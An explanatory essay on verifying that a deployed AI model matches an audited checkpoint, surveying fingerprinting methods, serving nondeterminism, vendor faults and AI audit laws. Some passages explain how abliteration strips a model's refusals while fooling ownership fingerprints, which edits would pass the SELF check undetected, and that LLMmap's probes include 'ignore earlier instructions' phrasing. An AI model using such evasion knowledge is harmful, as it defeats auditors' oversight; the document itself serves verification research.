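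Their remedy adds a training penalty for "same" pairs that are not similar enough and "different" pairs that are too similar, using the same two limits for every class. It cut the inconsistency score by up to 77% on a set of bird pictures whose classes had all appeared in training, and by 4% to 65% on two datasets with unseen classes. The tests covered false acceptance rates between 1% and 10%, which are much higher than a certifier would want. The researchers also say the method can fail when the test data differ greatly from the training data.

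Another remedy leaves the network unchanged and rescales each score according to how the same picture compares with a fixed set of other faces. Geradts found that, on real faces degraded to CCTV quality, one version reduced the ratio between the highest and lowest group false match rates from 3.2–3.9 to 1.8–2.3. On real surveillance pictures, however, the same version produced evidence of a match for 4–7% of pairs showing different people, compared with 0.5% for a simpler version. An auditor who adopted such a method, with other AI models in place of the other faces, would have to validate it separately.

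The threshold fails an auditor most seriously when impostors are closer to the reference than any in the calibration data. Geradts generated "twins", pairs of synthetic faces made from one written description. At a threshold that let through 0.1% of ordinary impostor pairs, face recognition systems matched between 47% and 66% of the twins in passport photographs. The image generator made faces more alike than real ones, so the exact figures may not carry over to real siblings.

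AI models can also be closely related, which makes a threshold hard to set. In *TokenPrint*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) compared 32 models by the words they rank as likely continuations of 250 fixed prompts. On a scale from 0 to 1, models with no documented relationship had an average similarity of 0.22. Qwen2.5-32B scored 0.81 against its instruction-tuned version, which was trained further to follow instructions. A heavily quantized copy of the tuned model scored 0.82 against its original. A threshold that accepts the quantized copy and rejects the untuned model would have to fall between these two scores, which are only 0.01 apart. Wu and colleagues offer no threshold for judging single pairs, because the scores for different kinds of relationship overlap.

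### How many comparisons a low error rate needs

Suppose a test wrongly accepts impostors at a true rate p, and an auditor runs n independent impostor trials. The probability of seeing no false acceptance is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that is still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one for which this probability equals 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is the rule of three, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends it for samples larger than 30 and stresses that seeing no side effects doesn't prove that a drug has none. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* allows other confidence levels, which change the numerator. For 99% confidence, it is about 4.6.

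To show that the false acceptance rate is below 0.1%, an auditor therefore needs about 3,000 independent comparisons between different models with no errors. Existing tests are far smaller. He et al. first tried their fingerprint on 14 unrelated pairs. None had a similarity above 0.23, while every related pair scored at least 0.91. But by the exact formula, 14 trials without an error are compatible with a false acceptance rate of up to 19%. When they extended the test to 90 unrelated pairs, a threshold of 0.9 accepted four of them, or 4.4%. The LFW face test that Viotto et al. used was also too small. It had about 820 "different" pairs, so even a perfect result would only have shown that the rate was below roughly 0.4%.

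The trials must also be independent, but comparisons that share a model are not. The 32 models in Wu and colleagues' study form 496 pairs, but if one model resembles all the others, it affects all 31 pairs that include it. Fogliato, Patil and Perona (2023), in *Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks*, simulated two equally accurate matching systems and found that confidence intervals that ignore this dependence could make one look worse. For false acceptances among G identities, they recommend an interval that assumes at least G/2 independent comparisons, which is the number of pairs one can form using each identity only once. The assumed number is higher if the data show that the dependence is weak.

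An auditor who has seen no false acceptances can't estimate the dependence between pairs from errors, so G/2 is the cautious number of comparisons to count. For 32 models, that gives 16 comparisons and an upper limit of about 17% on the false acceptance rate, whereas counting all 496 pairs would give 0.6%. At the cautious count, showing that a method's false acceptance rate is below 0.1% for models in general would take about 6,000 unrelated models. If the claim concerns only one audited checkpoint, 3,000 would be enough, because each other model supplies one trial against that checkpoint's template.

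Even 3,000 impostors is far more than anyone has. The 32 models in Wu and colleagues' study come from only nine families of developers, and some are successive versions or fine-tuned copies of others. Asking each model more questions makes its measured distance more precise but doesn't add new impostors.

Modified copies are easier to obtain because an auditor can make them. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, notes that the rule of three also applies to subgroups, such as patients of one age group. An auditor could likewise fine-tune 3,000 copies of a small checkpoint and calculate a separate upper limit on the false acceptance rate for them. If the check rejected every copy, that limit would be about 0.1%, but it would apply only to copies made that way.

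## What counts as the same model as the audited one?

A false acceptance occurs when a verifier accepts an impostor, so the term has no definite meaning until someone decides which models count as impostors. An auditor who fine-tunes copies of a checkpoint to test a threshold has already decided that those copies do. Face verification rarely needs such a decision, because a photograph either shows the person being checked or it doesn't. But an AI provider might compress the audited checkpoint, run it on different chips or give it a new system prompt, and people can reasonably disagree about whether the result is still the audited model.

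### Six meanings of "same"

| Meaning | What a certificate could promise | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Identical file | The weights are exactly the ones the auditor evaluated | System prompt, sampling settings, faults in the serving software |
| Identical function | Every input leads to the same token probabilities, if the arithmetic is exact | The same |
| Identical up to numerical noise | The probabilities differ no more than honest hardware and software make them differ | Changes smaller than the noise |
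| Same distribution of answers | The service gives each answer about as often as the audited model did | Prompts that nobody tried |
| Same instance | Weights, precision, system prompt and sampling settings are all as audited | Other products built on the same weights |
| Same lineage | The model descends from the audited checkpoint | Whether any of the audit's findings still hold |

The order runs roughly from strictest to loosest, but "same instance" is hard to place. It is stricter than "identical file" because it covers settings that the file doesn't contain, but it is also looser if the certificate allows some variation in the answers.

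Those settings can change the answers a lot. Suppose a model gives one token a probability of 80% and another 20%. At temperature 1, the service picks the first token 80% of the time. At temperature 0.5, the software squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1, so the first token's share becomes 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or 94%. The distribution of answers changes even though the function is the same. Different functions can also produce the same answers. At temperature 0, a model that gives the first token 60% and one that gives it 90% both pick it every time, so no one can tell them apart by their answers to this prompt.

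### One function, many files

A small network shows why "identical function" is looser than "identical file". It has one input x, two hidden units h₁ and h₂, and one output y:

h₁ = max(0, 2x), h₂ = max(0, 5 − x), y = 3h₁ + 4h₂

For x = 1, the hidden units give 2 and 4, and the output is 3·2 + 4·4 = 22. Now swap the two units, together with their connections:

h₁ = max(0, 5 − x), h₂ = max(0, 2x), y = 4h₁ + 3h₂

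The output for x = 1 is 4·4 + 3·2 = 22 again. The two networks give the same output for every other x too, because they add the same two terms in the opposite order.

The files differ, however. If a file lists the multipliers of x, then the constants, then the output weights, the first network is stored as (2, −1, 0, 5, 3, 4) and the second as (−1, 2, 5, 0, 4, 3). Their hashes don't match, and the straight-line distance between the two lists is √70, or about 8.4. Now suppose a copy of the first network is damaged so that its last number is 0, cutting off the second hidden unit. Its file is only 4 away from the original, yet for x = 1 it gives 6 where the original gives 22. An auditor using this distance would rank the damaged network as closer to the original than the second network, which gives the same outputs as the original.

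The n hidden units in a layer can be ordered in n! ways, so 10 units allow 3,628,800 different files for the same function. Rescaling adds infinitely many more. For example, h₁ in the first network could become max(0, 4x) if its output weight fell from 3 to 1.5. A method that fingerprints the weights has to ignore these changes or undo them before comparing models.

### Honest variation

The swap above is exact because a + b = b + a holds in a computer's arithmetic. With three or more terms, the grouping can change the total, because the computer keeps a limited number of digits and rounds after each addition. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) gives an extreme example in which (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. Adding one set of eight numbers in 10,000 random orders gave 102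 different totals, although the correct total was zero.

In a language model these errors are usually tiny. But when two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny error can change which one the software picks, and every later token depends on that choice. Thinking Machines, an AI company, gave Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. It got 80 different answers, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 answers had the same first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

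Thinking Machines found that the main cause of differing answers is the way a server groups several users' requests into a batch. Engineers often blame parallel processors that finish their work in an unpredictable order. The size of the batch affects the order in which the server adds numbers, so a request goes through a slightly different calculation when the service is busy. When the company rewrote the operations so that the order no longer depended on the batch, all 1,000 answers were identical. The new operations were slower. In a test on a smaller model, the time to answer 1,000 requests rose from 26 seconds to 55, and to 42 after some improvement.

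Server load, like pose and lighting in face verification, therefore changes the sample but not the identity. Hardware has the same effect. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and version of the graphics chips (GPUs) can noticeably change a model's answers. The effect is strongest in models that reason at length before answering, because an early rounding difference can change all the reasoning that follows.

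An auditor could demand exact agreement if the provider used the rewritten operations and both ran the same software on the same kind of chip. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, point out that real services often mix kinds of chip and software, so a check has to tolerate some variation. They suggest measuring that variation on a pool of set-ups that everyone accepts as honest. Whoever admits set-ups to the pool decides what counts as the same model, much as the person who labels a Siamese network's training pairs decides what counts as a match.

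### When the weights are right and the service is wrong

Rounding is a small nuisance compared with what serving software can do to a model. The Chinese company Moonshot AI publishes the weights of its model Kimi K2, and many vendors serve it. After users complained that results varied, the company released Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier*, which sends 4,000 requests to each service and compares the responses with those of the company's own API. The main score measures agreement on when to call a tool, such as a web search:

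F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

P is the share of the vendor's tool calls that the official API also made, and R is the share of the official API's tool calls that the vendor also made.

Even on the official API, repeated runs of the same model don't fully agree with each other. Runs of K2 0905 scored 84% on average and 82.71% at worst, so Moonshot AI set the pass mark at 80%. In November 2025 most vendors passed, but Groq scored 69.52% and Nebius 50.60%. Moonshot AI based the pass mark only on the official API runs, and nobody has shown how many altered models would also score above 80%.

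A second score gives the share of tool calls in the correct format. The official API reached 100%, while four vendors that had passed on the first score reached only about 72%. Those lower scores are not suspicious in themselves, because two widely used open-source serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, scored 76% and 73% on the same test. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* attributes the gap to the "Enforcer", a component of the official API that stops the model from calling tools that the request didn't offer. vLLM had no equivalent. The reference in this comparison was therefore the weights plus some software that Moonshot had not released with them.

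The same article describes an engineer's first attempt to run the published weights on vLLM. The official API made more than 1,200 successful tool calls, and the engineer's copy made 218. Most of the trouble came from how vLLM assembled the prompt. It dropped a setting that adds a marker where the model's answer should begin, so the model often continued the user's text. After the formatting was fixed, the copy made about 1,000 successful calls with the same weights, and its agreement score was 83.57%, nearly the same as the official API's score against itself.

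A check on answers would have rejected that first copy. This would be a false rejection if "same" means "identical file", but a correct one if it means "same instance", because users of that copy would have got a much worse system than the one Moonshot tested. Moonshot AI says in *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* that differences between its own API and other vendors' are widespread, and it traces many of the odd benchmark scores that users reported to wrong sampling settings.

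A developer that serves its own model can make similar mistakes. When users complained that Claude 3 had got worse, Jason Clinton of Anthropic replied that the model file never changes and that every server loads the same one (quoted by the programmer Willison). Such an assurance can be true without covering what users care about. Anthropic says in its incident report *Model output quality* (2025) that a bug degraded a small percentage of Claude Sonnet 4's answers from 5 August to 4 September 2025. It opened the public incident around the start of September, about four weeks after the bug began.

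Moonshot AI could compare its vendors with a working reference, but in Anthropic's case the reference itself was faulty. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), one bug sent requests to the wrong servers and affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in its worst hour, on 31 August. Two other bugs overlapped with it. A wrong setting on some servers corrupted the output of three models, and a fault in a compiler, which translates programs for particular chips, affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. In that worst hour, the name "Sonnet 4" covered at least two instances, one for 84% of requests and another for the rest, so an auditor's questions might have reached only the healthy one.

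In spring 2026 the fault lay even further from the weights. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces weeks of complaints about its programming assistant to three changes:

- From 4 March to 7 April, the assistant told the model to put less effort into reasoning by default.
- From 26 March to 10 April, a bug in long-idle sessions kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning.
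- From 16 to 20 April, a new line in the system prompt limited the length of answers, and one evaluation later showed that it cost 3% in performance.

None of this affected the API, so an auditor who tested the model there would have found nothing wrong. The resulting certificate would not have described what the assistant's users were getting. A certificate for an instance therefore has to name the product and its settings as well as the model.

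### What a method ignores decides which question it answers

Let F(M) be the fingerprint of a model M, and let g be a change to the model, such as fine-tuning. If F(g(M)) = F(M), the method is invariant to g. The distance between the fingerprints is then zero, so no threshold can detect the change. Approximate invariance is nearly as bad. If fine-tuning moves the fingerprint no further than heavy server load does, any threshold that accepts the audited model under heavy load will also accept the fine-tuned one.

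Every practical method needs some invariance, or it would reject honest copies. But most fingerprints for AI models were designed to settle ownership disputes, in which a developer suspects that a rival's product is a copy of its own model. The rival may have fine-tuned or compressed the copy to disguise it, so a good ownership fingerprint still matches after those changes.

| Change | An ownership check should | A certification check should |
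|---|---|---|
| Swapped hidden units, rounding errors | ignore it | ignore it, unless the certificate is for an identical file |
| Quantization | ignore it | notice it |
| Fine-tuning | ignore it | notice it |
| New system prompt or temperature | ignore it | notice it, if the certificate is for an instance |
| A model trained independently | notice it | notice it |

The two checks also face opposite kinds of cheating. Researchers make ownership fingerprints hard to remove because a thief wants the copy to look different from the original. A provider that has altered a certified model wants it to look unchanged, and a fingerprint that is hard to remove helps the provider do this with no extra effort.

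Richardeau, Dashyan and colleagues (2026) make this case in *FLIPS* on behalf of regulators, who care about how a deployed model behaves and much less about where it came from. Their clearest example is abliteration, an edit to a model's weights that disables its learned refusals. When they gave abliterated models to LLMmap, a leading ownership method, it generally identified them as the originals. That answer is correct for a developer looking for stolen models, but it is a false acceptance for an auditor who had certified the original as safe. Their own method, FLIPS, is designed to tell instances apart and makes this mistake less often.

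Less deliberate changes can also matter. Richardeau and colleagues cite studies in which fine-tuning on toxic code made a model's behaviour toxic more generally, and others in which quantization increased stereotyping or harmful answers. Raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1.0 can shift benchmark scores by up to 10%. An ownership fingerprint would still match after any of these changes.

One objection is that a check this sensitive will flag many harmless changes. Plenty of quantized copies are as safe as their originals, and a provider that tunes its system prompt every week would constantly fail the check. Richardeau and colleagues reasonably reply that failing to match anything in the regulator's database isn't a violation, and that the regulator can evaluate the service and add it as a new reference. A false rejection then leads to an extra evaluation, while a false acceptance applies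 safety findings to a model that nobody evaluated. The reply is weaker if evaluations take months and instances last days. In that case an auditor might do better to evaluate the likely variants in advance, such as the provider's usual quantized version, and enrol each of them. That is safer than making the fingerprint ignore quantization, which would let in every quantized copy, including untested ones.

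### What the law ties to a particular model

Laws on advanced AI attach duties to models, but they largely let developers decide when a model has become a different one. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep their technical documentation up to date, and requires a new assessment of a high-risk system after a "substantial modification". Ristea and Mavroudis complain that the old audit still counts until the provider declares a change.

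California enacted SB 53, its frontier AI law, in September 2025 (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). The law requires developers to publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one (Mayer Brown, 2025). New York's RAISE Act follows much the same template (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Unlike Illinois, neither state requires an independent audit (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*), so there may be no outside auditor's finding to compare the deployed model with.

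Illinois goes further by requiring some developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The requirement applies to those with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from self-reporting to independent verification. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with its duties, such as publishing and following a safety framework, and must assess its internal controls. But the audit provisions don't require anyone to check that the deployed weights are the ones the developer assessed.

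The transparency report wouldn't help an outsider to check either, because the Illinois Act doesn't require a hash, a fingerprint or any other identifier of the weights. The report has to give the model's release date, languages, output types, intended uses and restrictions, and large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments. The Act calls for these summaries in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims", but nothing in them has to identify the model precisely enough to compare it with a deployed one.

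The law requires a new report for a "substantially modified" model, and each large developer's framework must describe how the developer decides whether a model has been substantially modified. Two developers could therefore treat the same light fine-tuning differently. The law's idea of sameness is close to lineage, with an exception for changes the developer considers large. Its definition of a frontier model also fits this idea, because it counts the computing power used for the original training together with that used for later fine-tuning.

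Some provisions could still support an identity check. The Act prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which might cover a developer that knowingly published one model's results under another's name. It also gives the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, although the developer may require the auditor to examine them on the developer's premises and take no copies. An auditor who wanted to compare the deployed weights with the assessed ones could argue that this access covers both, but the Act does not require the auditor to ask for them.

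## Can similarity between weights show that a model is the audited checkpoint?

Suppose an auditor can read both the audited weights and the weights on the provider's servers. If the two files differ, the auditor has to find out whether the provider trained the weights further or only converted or compressed them. Measuring similarity is a poor way to do this, because most published methods give a fine-tuned model nearly the same score as a perfect copy.

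### Cosine similarity

The simplest method writes out all the weights of each model as one long list and measures the angle between the two lists. For lists u and v,

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here u · v is the sum of the products of corresponding entries, and the norm ‖u‖ is the square root of the sum of u's squared entries. A cosine of 1 means the lists point in the same direction, and 0 means they are orthogonal (at right angles).

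*HuRef* (Zeng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) compared LLaMA-7B with ten models that other developers had made by training it further. The cosine similarity between their weights and LLaMA-7B's ranged from 0.9958 to 0.9998, even though one had been trained to handle images and two on 20 gigabytes of Chinese text. Four models of the same size trained from scratch scored between 0.01 and 0.02. Cosine similarity is therefore very good at showing whether one model was derived from another, but a certifier who had audited LLaMA-7B would need to reject all ten derived models despite their high scores.

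A little arithmetic shows why they score so high. Suppose fine-tuning adds a change e to the weights w, where e is orthogonal to w and its norm is 1% of w's. Then w · (w + e) = ‖w‖², and the norm of w + e is ‖w‖√(1 + 0.01²), so

cos(w, w + e) = 1/√(1 + 0.0001) ≈ 0.99995

The formula depends only on the size of the change, so removing the model's refusals of dangerous requests gives the same cosine as harmless rounding noise of the same size.

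*modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes a tool that estimates the cosine from a sample of each model's weights. The table combines two results from that paper with one from HuRef. The table's last column gives the size of the orthogonal change that would produce each cosine.

| Model | Original | Cosine | Change, as a share of the norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nous-Hermes, fine-tuned | Llama-2-7B | 0.9998 | 2% |
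| 4-bit quantized copy | Mistral-7B | 0.998 | 6% |
| Chinese-Alpaca, trained further on Chinese text | LLaMA-7B | 0.996 | 9% |

The fine-tuned Nous-Hermes is closer to its original than the quantized copy is to its own, so any threshold that accepts the copy also accepts Nous-Hermes. The tool labelled Nous-Hermes a quantized copy because the cosine was above 0.999 and the two files used different number formats. The two models have different originals, but Bin Adil and Aamir report more generally that at four bits and below, rounding noise and light fine-tuning produce cosines in the same range.

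A model can lose most of its ability while its weights stay very similar to the original's. Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B with an extra penalty that pushed its weights away from the original. When the cosine similarity between the two sets of weights was 0.97, the model's average score on eight benchmarks was 40, compared with 63 after ordinary fine-tuning and about 33 for what they call random guessing. This helps owners identify stolen models, because a thief can't easily disguise one by training it. But for an auditor, high similarity doesn't guarantee that the deployed model performs like the audited one.

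### Signatures that survive reordering

A cosine similarity check can also reject a faithful copy, because reordering a network's hidden units changes the order of its weights but not the function it computes. When Tang, Wu and colleagues reordered units throughout Llama-3.1-8B in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026), the cosine similarity between the reordered and original weights fell to 0.04.

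HuRef, an early answer to this problem, multiplies certain weight matrices together so that the reorderings cancel out, then feeds the products to a neural network that computes an embedding. This is the closest thing to a Siamese network for weights. Zeng and colleagues trained it on random matrices, using a contrastive loss that pulled each matrix towards a slightly noisy copy and pushed it away from an unrelated one. An image generator then turned the embedding into a picture of a dog, so that people could see that related models produced similar pictures. Because the network is trained to treat slightly noisy copies as the same, it learns to ignore small changes, which are the ones a certifier most needs to detect.

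*SELF* (Zhang, Xu and Zheng, 2025) uses a fixed calculation instead of a trained network. It starts from two matrices in a model's attention layers, W_Q and W_K, which determine how strongly each token draws on earlier ones. They affect the output only through their product, so somebody could double every number in W_Q and halve every number in W_K without changing the model's answers. SELF therefore computes W_Q W_Kᵀ and W_Qᵀ W_K, where ᵀ means swapping rows and columns.

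SELF takes the 256 largest singular values of the first product, which measure how much a matrix stretches space along its main directions. It also takes the 256 largest eigenvalues of the second product, which are the factors by which a matrix scales the directions it doesn't turn. Reordering units changes neither set. SELF computes both sets for each of the first eight layers, scales each set, as a vector, to length 1, and combines them into a fingerprint of 4,096 numbers. The distance between two models is the sum of the absolute differences between corresponding numbers in their fingerprints, and a distance below 24 counts as a match.

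The main test used Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-2-7B as originals. Their descendants were within a distance of 21, and ten unrelated models were at least 34 away. On a benchmark of 65 models from seven lineages, SELF classified 99.6% of pairs correctly. That figure is somewhat inflated because Zhang, Xu and Zheng chose the threshold of 24 partly for its accuracy on this benchmark, where it performed best.

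### Comparing activations

Other methods run both models on the same prompts and compare their activations, the numbers that the units produce while processing text. But unit 5 in one model needn't correspond to unit 5 in the other, and the models may have different numbers of units. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) avoids this problem by comparing the relationships between prompts within each model.

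Let X hold one model's activations, with a row for each prompt and a column for each unit, and let Y hold the other's. First subtract each column's average. Then K = XXᵀ is a table of how alike the first model's activations are for every pair of prompts, and L = YYᵀ is the same table for the second model. The similarity is

CKA = tr(KL) / √(tr(KK) · tr(LL))

where tr(KL) works out as the sum of the products of matching entries in K and L. CKA is thus the cosine similarity between the two tables.

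For example, suppose each model has one unit, and three prompts produce activations of 1, 2 and 3 in the first model and 1, 2 and 6 in the second. Subtracting each model's average gives (−1, 0, 1) and (−2, −1, 3), so CKA is 25/28, or about 0.89. Doubling all of one model's activations would not change CKA, and neither would reordering the units of a larger model.

*REEF* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used CKA to compare Llama-2-7B with other models on 200 questions. Llama-2-7B's descendants averaged 0.96 and unrelated models 0.24. The gap was much smaller in later tests by Tang and colleagues, who applied the method to 14 models from seven families. Related pairs averaged 0.84 and unrelated pairs 0.72, with considerable overlap.

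They identify two causes. One is a statistical bias that appears when there are far more units than prompts. Random activations for different prompts are then almost orthogonal, so both tables look alike, with large numbers on the diagonal and small ones elsewhere. With 200 prompts and 8,192 units, two independent sets of random numbers had a CKA of 0.976. A corrected formula reduced this to 0.001. *Network of Theseus (like the ship)* (2025) reports the same problem in real networks, with a CKA of 0.98 between parts of a trained GPT-2 model and parts of a smaller one with random weights.

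The other cause is that separately trained models develop similar activations, probably because they learn from similar text. Even with the corrected formula, seven unrelated models had an average similarity of 0.69, which fell to 0.46 when Tang and colleagues replaced the models' weights with random ones. Qwen3-1.7B was slightly more similar to the separately trained Qwen2.5-7B than to its own instruction-tuned version.

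CKA scores also depend on the prompts. Zhang, Xu and Zheng compared Llama-2-7B with seven unrelated models and got scores of 0.19 to 0.24 on the questions that REEF used, but 0.59 to 0.68 on another dataset, SST2. *FNF* (2026), which proposes a rival fingerprint, also reports consistently high CKA between clearly unrelated models.

Zeng et al. (2026), in *AWM*, matched up the units of the two models and then applied the corrected formula to the weights themselves. They separated 60 related pairs from 90 unrelated ones without an error. The related pairs include models that developers had changed in six ways after the original training, and the method identified all of these as relatives.

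### Comparing how activations change from layer to layer

Tang and colleagues propose a method called TrFP, which follows a prompt through the model. A language model processes text in a stack of layers, and each layer updates a list of numbers called the hidden state. TrFP takes the hidden state at the prompt's last token and records three numbers for each layer:

- the size of the layer's update, divided by the size of the state before it
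- how much that ratio has changed since the previous layer
- how far the state now is from where it started

Suppose the state starts at (3, 4), moves to (6, 8) after one layer and to (6, 0) after two. The first update and the starting state both have length 5, so the ratio of their lengths is 1. The second update has length 8 and the state it acts on has length 10, so the ratio is 0.8, a change of −0.2 from the first ratio. The state is then 5 from its starting point. Reordering the units changes none of these numbers. TrFP collects them for 200 prompts, standardises them and averages the cosine similarity between the two models at matching depths. A score of at least 0.5 counts as a match.

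The main test covered 56 models from seven families. TrFP scores averaged 0.887 for related pairs and 0.248 for unrelated pairs, and TrFP classified all 770 pairs correctly. At the same threshold, REEF classified every unrelated pair as related. AttnDiff did so for 71% of them, although its paper reports similarities below 0.22 between unrelated families.

### The same results as a test for certification

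The table shows how SELF and TrFP scored models after common changes. A low SELF distance or a high TrFP similarity means a close match.

| Change | SELF distance (match below 24) | TrFP similarity (match from 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning of Llama-2-7B on 5 million to 700 billion tokens | 0.46 to 12.7 | 0.9993 to 0.9999 |
| Pruning of Llama-2-7B to 1.3 or 2.7 billion weights | 9.8 to 23.3 | 0.88 to 0.9996 |
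| Quantization | 0.004 to 0.016 | 0.83 to 0.92 |
| Merging of three models into one | 2.1 to 2.2 | 0.80 to 0.81 |
| Reordering of units | 0.005 | 0.997 to 0.998 |

Pruning removes weights to make a model smaller, and merging combines the weights of several models. Some of the pruned models were also trained further. Every entry in the table counts as a match, which is the right result for tracing lineage. For a certifier, however, the fine-tuned, pruned and merged models are false acceptances, and the quantized ones may be too, depending on what the certificate covers.

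A stricter threshold wouldn't make TrFP work for this check. Its scores for models fine-tuned on up to 700 billion tokens are higher than those for quantized copies, and even slightly higher than those for copies that differ only in the order of their units. The rows use different original models, so small gaps may not mean much, but the gap between fine-tuning and quantization is large. A threshold of 0.8, which would accept the quantized copies, would also accept every fine-tuned model in the table.

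SELF looks more promising. Quantized and reordered copies are within 0.02 of the original and fine-tuned models are at least 0.46 away, so a threshold of 0.1 would separate them. One reason for caution is that the 4-bit and 8-bit copies are exactly the same distance from the original in these tests, which is odd because 4-bit rounding is much coarser.

A more serious problem is that SELF uses only two matrices from each of eight layers. Zhang, Xu and Zheng report a distance of 0.6330 between the base Qwen2.5-7B and its instruction-tuned version, and the same distance between the base model and an abliterated version, which has its refusals disabled. The abliterated model was probably made from the instruction-tuned one by an edit that didn't change those matrices. If so, the distance between the two is zero, and an auditor who had certified the instruction-tuned model would accept the abliterated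 one at any threshold.

A fingerprint can target such edits. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes one computed from the part of a model's activations associated with refusing requests. The fingerprint's similarity to that of the original model stays above 0.9 after ordinary fine-tuning or quantization and drops to about 0.5 when somebody breaks the model's safety training. An auditor could use it to detect that kind of tampering, but other changes could still pass, for example if a model learned new dangerous skills and kept its refusals.

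### Where similarity still helps

Similarity is useful when a provider declares a format conversion that makes exact comparison fail. One example is conversion to GGUF, a popular format for running models on ordinary computers. The converter reorders some rows of the attention matrices in Llama-type models, and the files are often quantized as well. Bin Adil and Aamir reverse the reordering before comparing, which is how they got the cosine of 0.998 for the 4-bit copy of Mistral-7B. An unrelated model of the same shape scored 0.003.

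A high cosine similarity between the audited weights and the converted file confirms where the file came from, but it doesn't rule out a little fine-tuning before the conversion. If the conversion is repeatable, the auditor can run a stronger check by converting the audited weights the same way and comparing the two results exactly. If it isn't, the differences between individual weights are more informative than the cosine. Simple rounding moves each weight by at most half a rounding step, so a larger difference must have another cause. Fine-tuning that moved every weight by less than half a step could still go unnoticed.

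Comparing layers separately can also show where a model has changed. Suppose a model has 32 layers with equal norms, and the 1% change in the earlier example is all in one layer. The cosine for the whole model is still 0.99995, but it is 0.9984 for that layer and exactly 1 for the other 31.

Bin Adil and Aamir compared models layer by layer to work out how NeuralPipe-7B had been merged from two parent models. They estimated the mixture of the parents that best fitted each layer, and their estimates for the attention weights had a correlation of 0.999 with the proportions that the merge's author had published. An auditor who finds an undeclared change could use the same approach to decide what to ask the provider.

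The third use is tracing an unknown model. More than 60% of the models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, have no listed parent. *Think You've Eliminated Chinese AI?* (Townsend, 2026) reports Cisco research showing that a country-of-origin label can hide the models a product depends on. When Bin Adil and Aamir tested their tool on 13 models with documented parents, it identified the right parent every time. None of 107 unrelated pairs reached its threshold for a match. By the rule of three, the false match rate could still be as high as 2.8%, or higher if the pairs aren't independent.

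Such a search also needs scores from unrelated models for comparison. On 1 January 2026, the head of the Korean company Sionic AI claimed that its rival Upstage had derived its Solar Open 100B from a Chinese model, GLM-4.5-Air. According to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*, he pointed to a 96.8% similarity in parts of the LayerNorm parameters, which rescale the numbers passing through a model. Sionic AI's *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* later explained that these parameters are mostly positive and close together in many models, which inflates their cosine similarity. Two independent lists of numbers with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1 have a cosine similarity of about 1/(1 + 0.1²), or 0.99.

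## Can embeddings of a model's answers show that it is the audited checkpoint?

Most outside auditors can't read a provider's weights, so they have to take the fingerprint from the model's answers. In *LLMmap*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) trained a true Siamese network to recognise a language model from its answers to eight questions. They built it for security testers, who want to know which model runs inside an application, such as a shop's chatbot, before they look for weaknesses.

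### How LLMmap turns answers into a signature

A good question gets different answers from different models, but similar answers from the same model whatever its settings. Pasquini and colleagues collected about 50 candidates, then repeatedly added the one that most improved accuracy until they had eight. Two ask the model who created it and which model it is. Two ask for the size and cutoff date of its training data. One asks how to build a bomb, because models refuse in characteristic words. Two ask whether climate change is a pressing issue and whether 9/11 was real, and the last is a greeting in a mixture of English, French and Spanish. Three of the eight also tell the model to ignore its earlier instructions, which weakens the system prompt's influence.

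Asking a model for its name wouldn't be enough. Microsoft's Phi-3-mini identified itself as GPT-4 and Upstage's SOLAR identified itself as GPT-3, probably because their training data included text written by OpenAI's models. But a model that keeps giving the same wrong name is still easy to recognise.

LLMmap processes the answers in four steps:

1. A ready-made text-embedding model called E5 turns each question and each answer into 1,024 numbers. Joining the two gives 2,048 numbers per question.
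2. A trained layer compresses each of these eight vectors to 384 numbers.
3. A small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, combines the eight vectors with a ninth that belongs to no question. Its output for the ninth vector is the signature, which also has 384 numbers.
4. The program compares the signature with those in a database, using cosine similarity, and returns the name of the nearest one.

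Only the parts after E5 are trained. To train them, Pasquini and colleagues simulated 75 applications for each of 42 models, varying the temperature, the system prompt, and the templates for looking up documents or reasoning step by step. For the contrastive loss, a "same" pair was two sets of answers from one model under different settings, and a "different" pair was one set from each of two models. To enrol a model, they averaged its signatures over several settings.

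Training on these labels makes the network ignore differences in temperature and system prompt, which suits a security tester but not an auditor whose certificate covers a particular instance.

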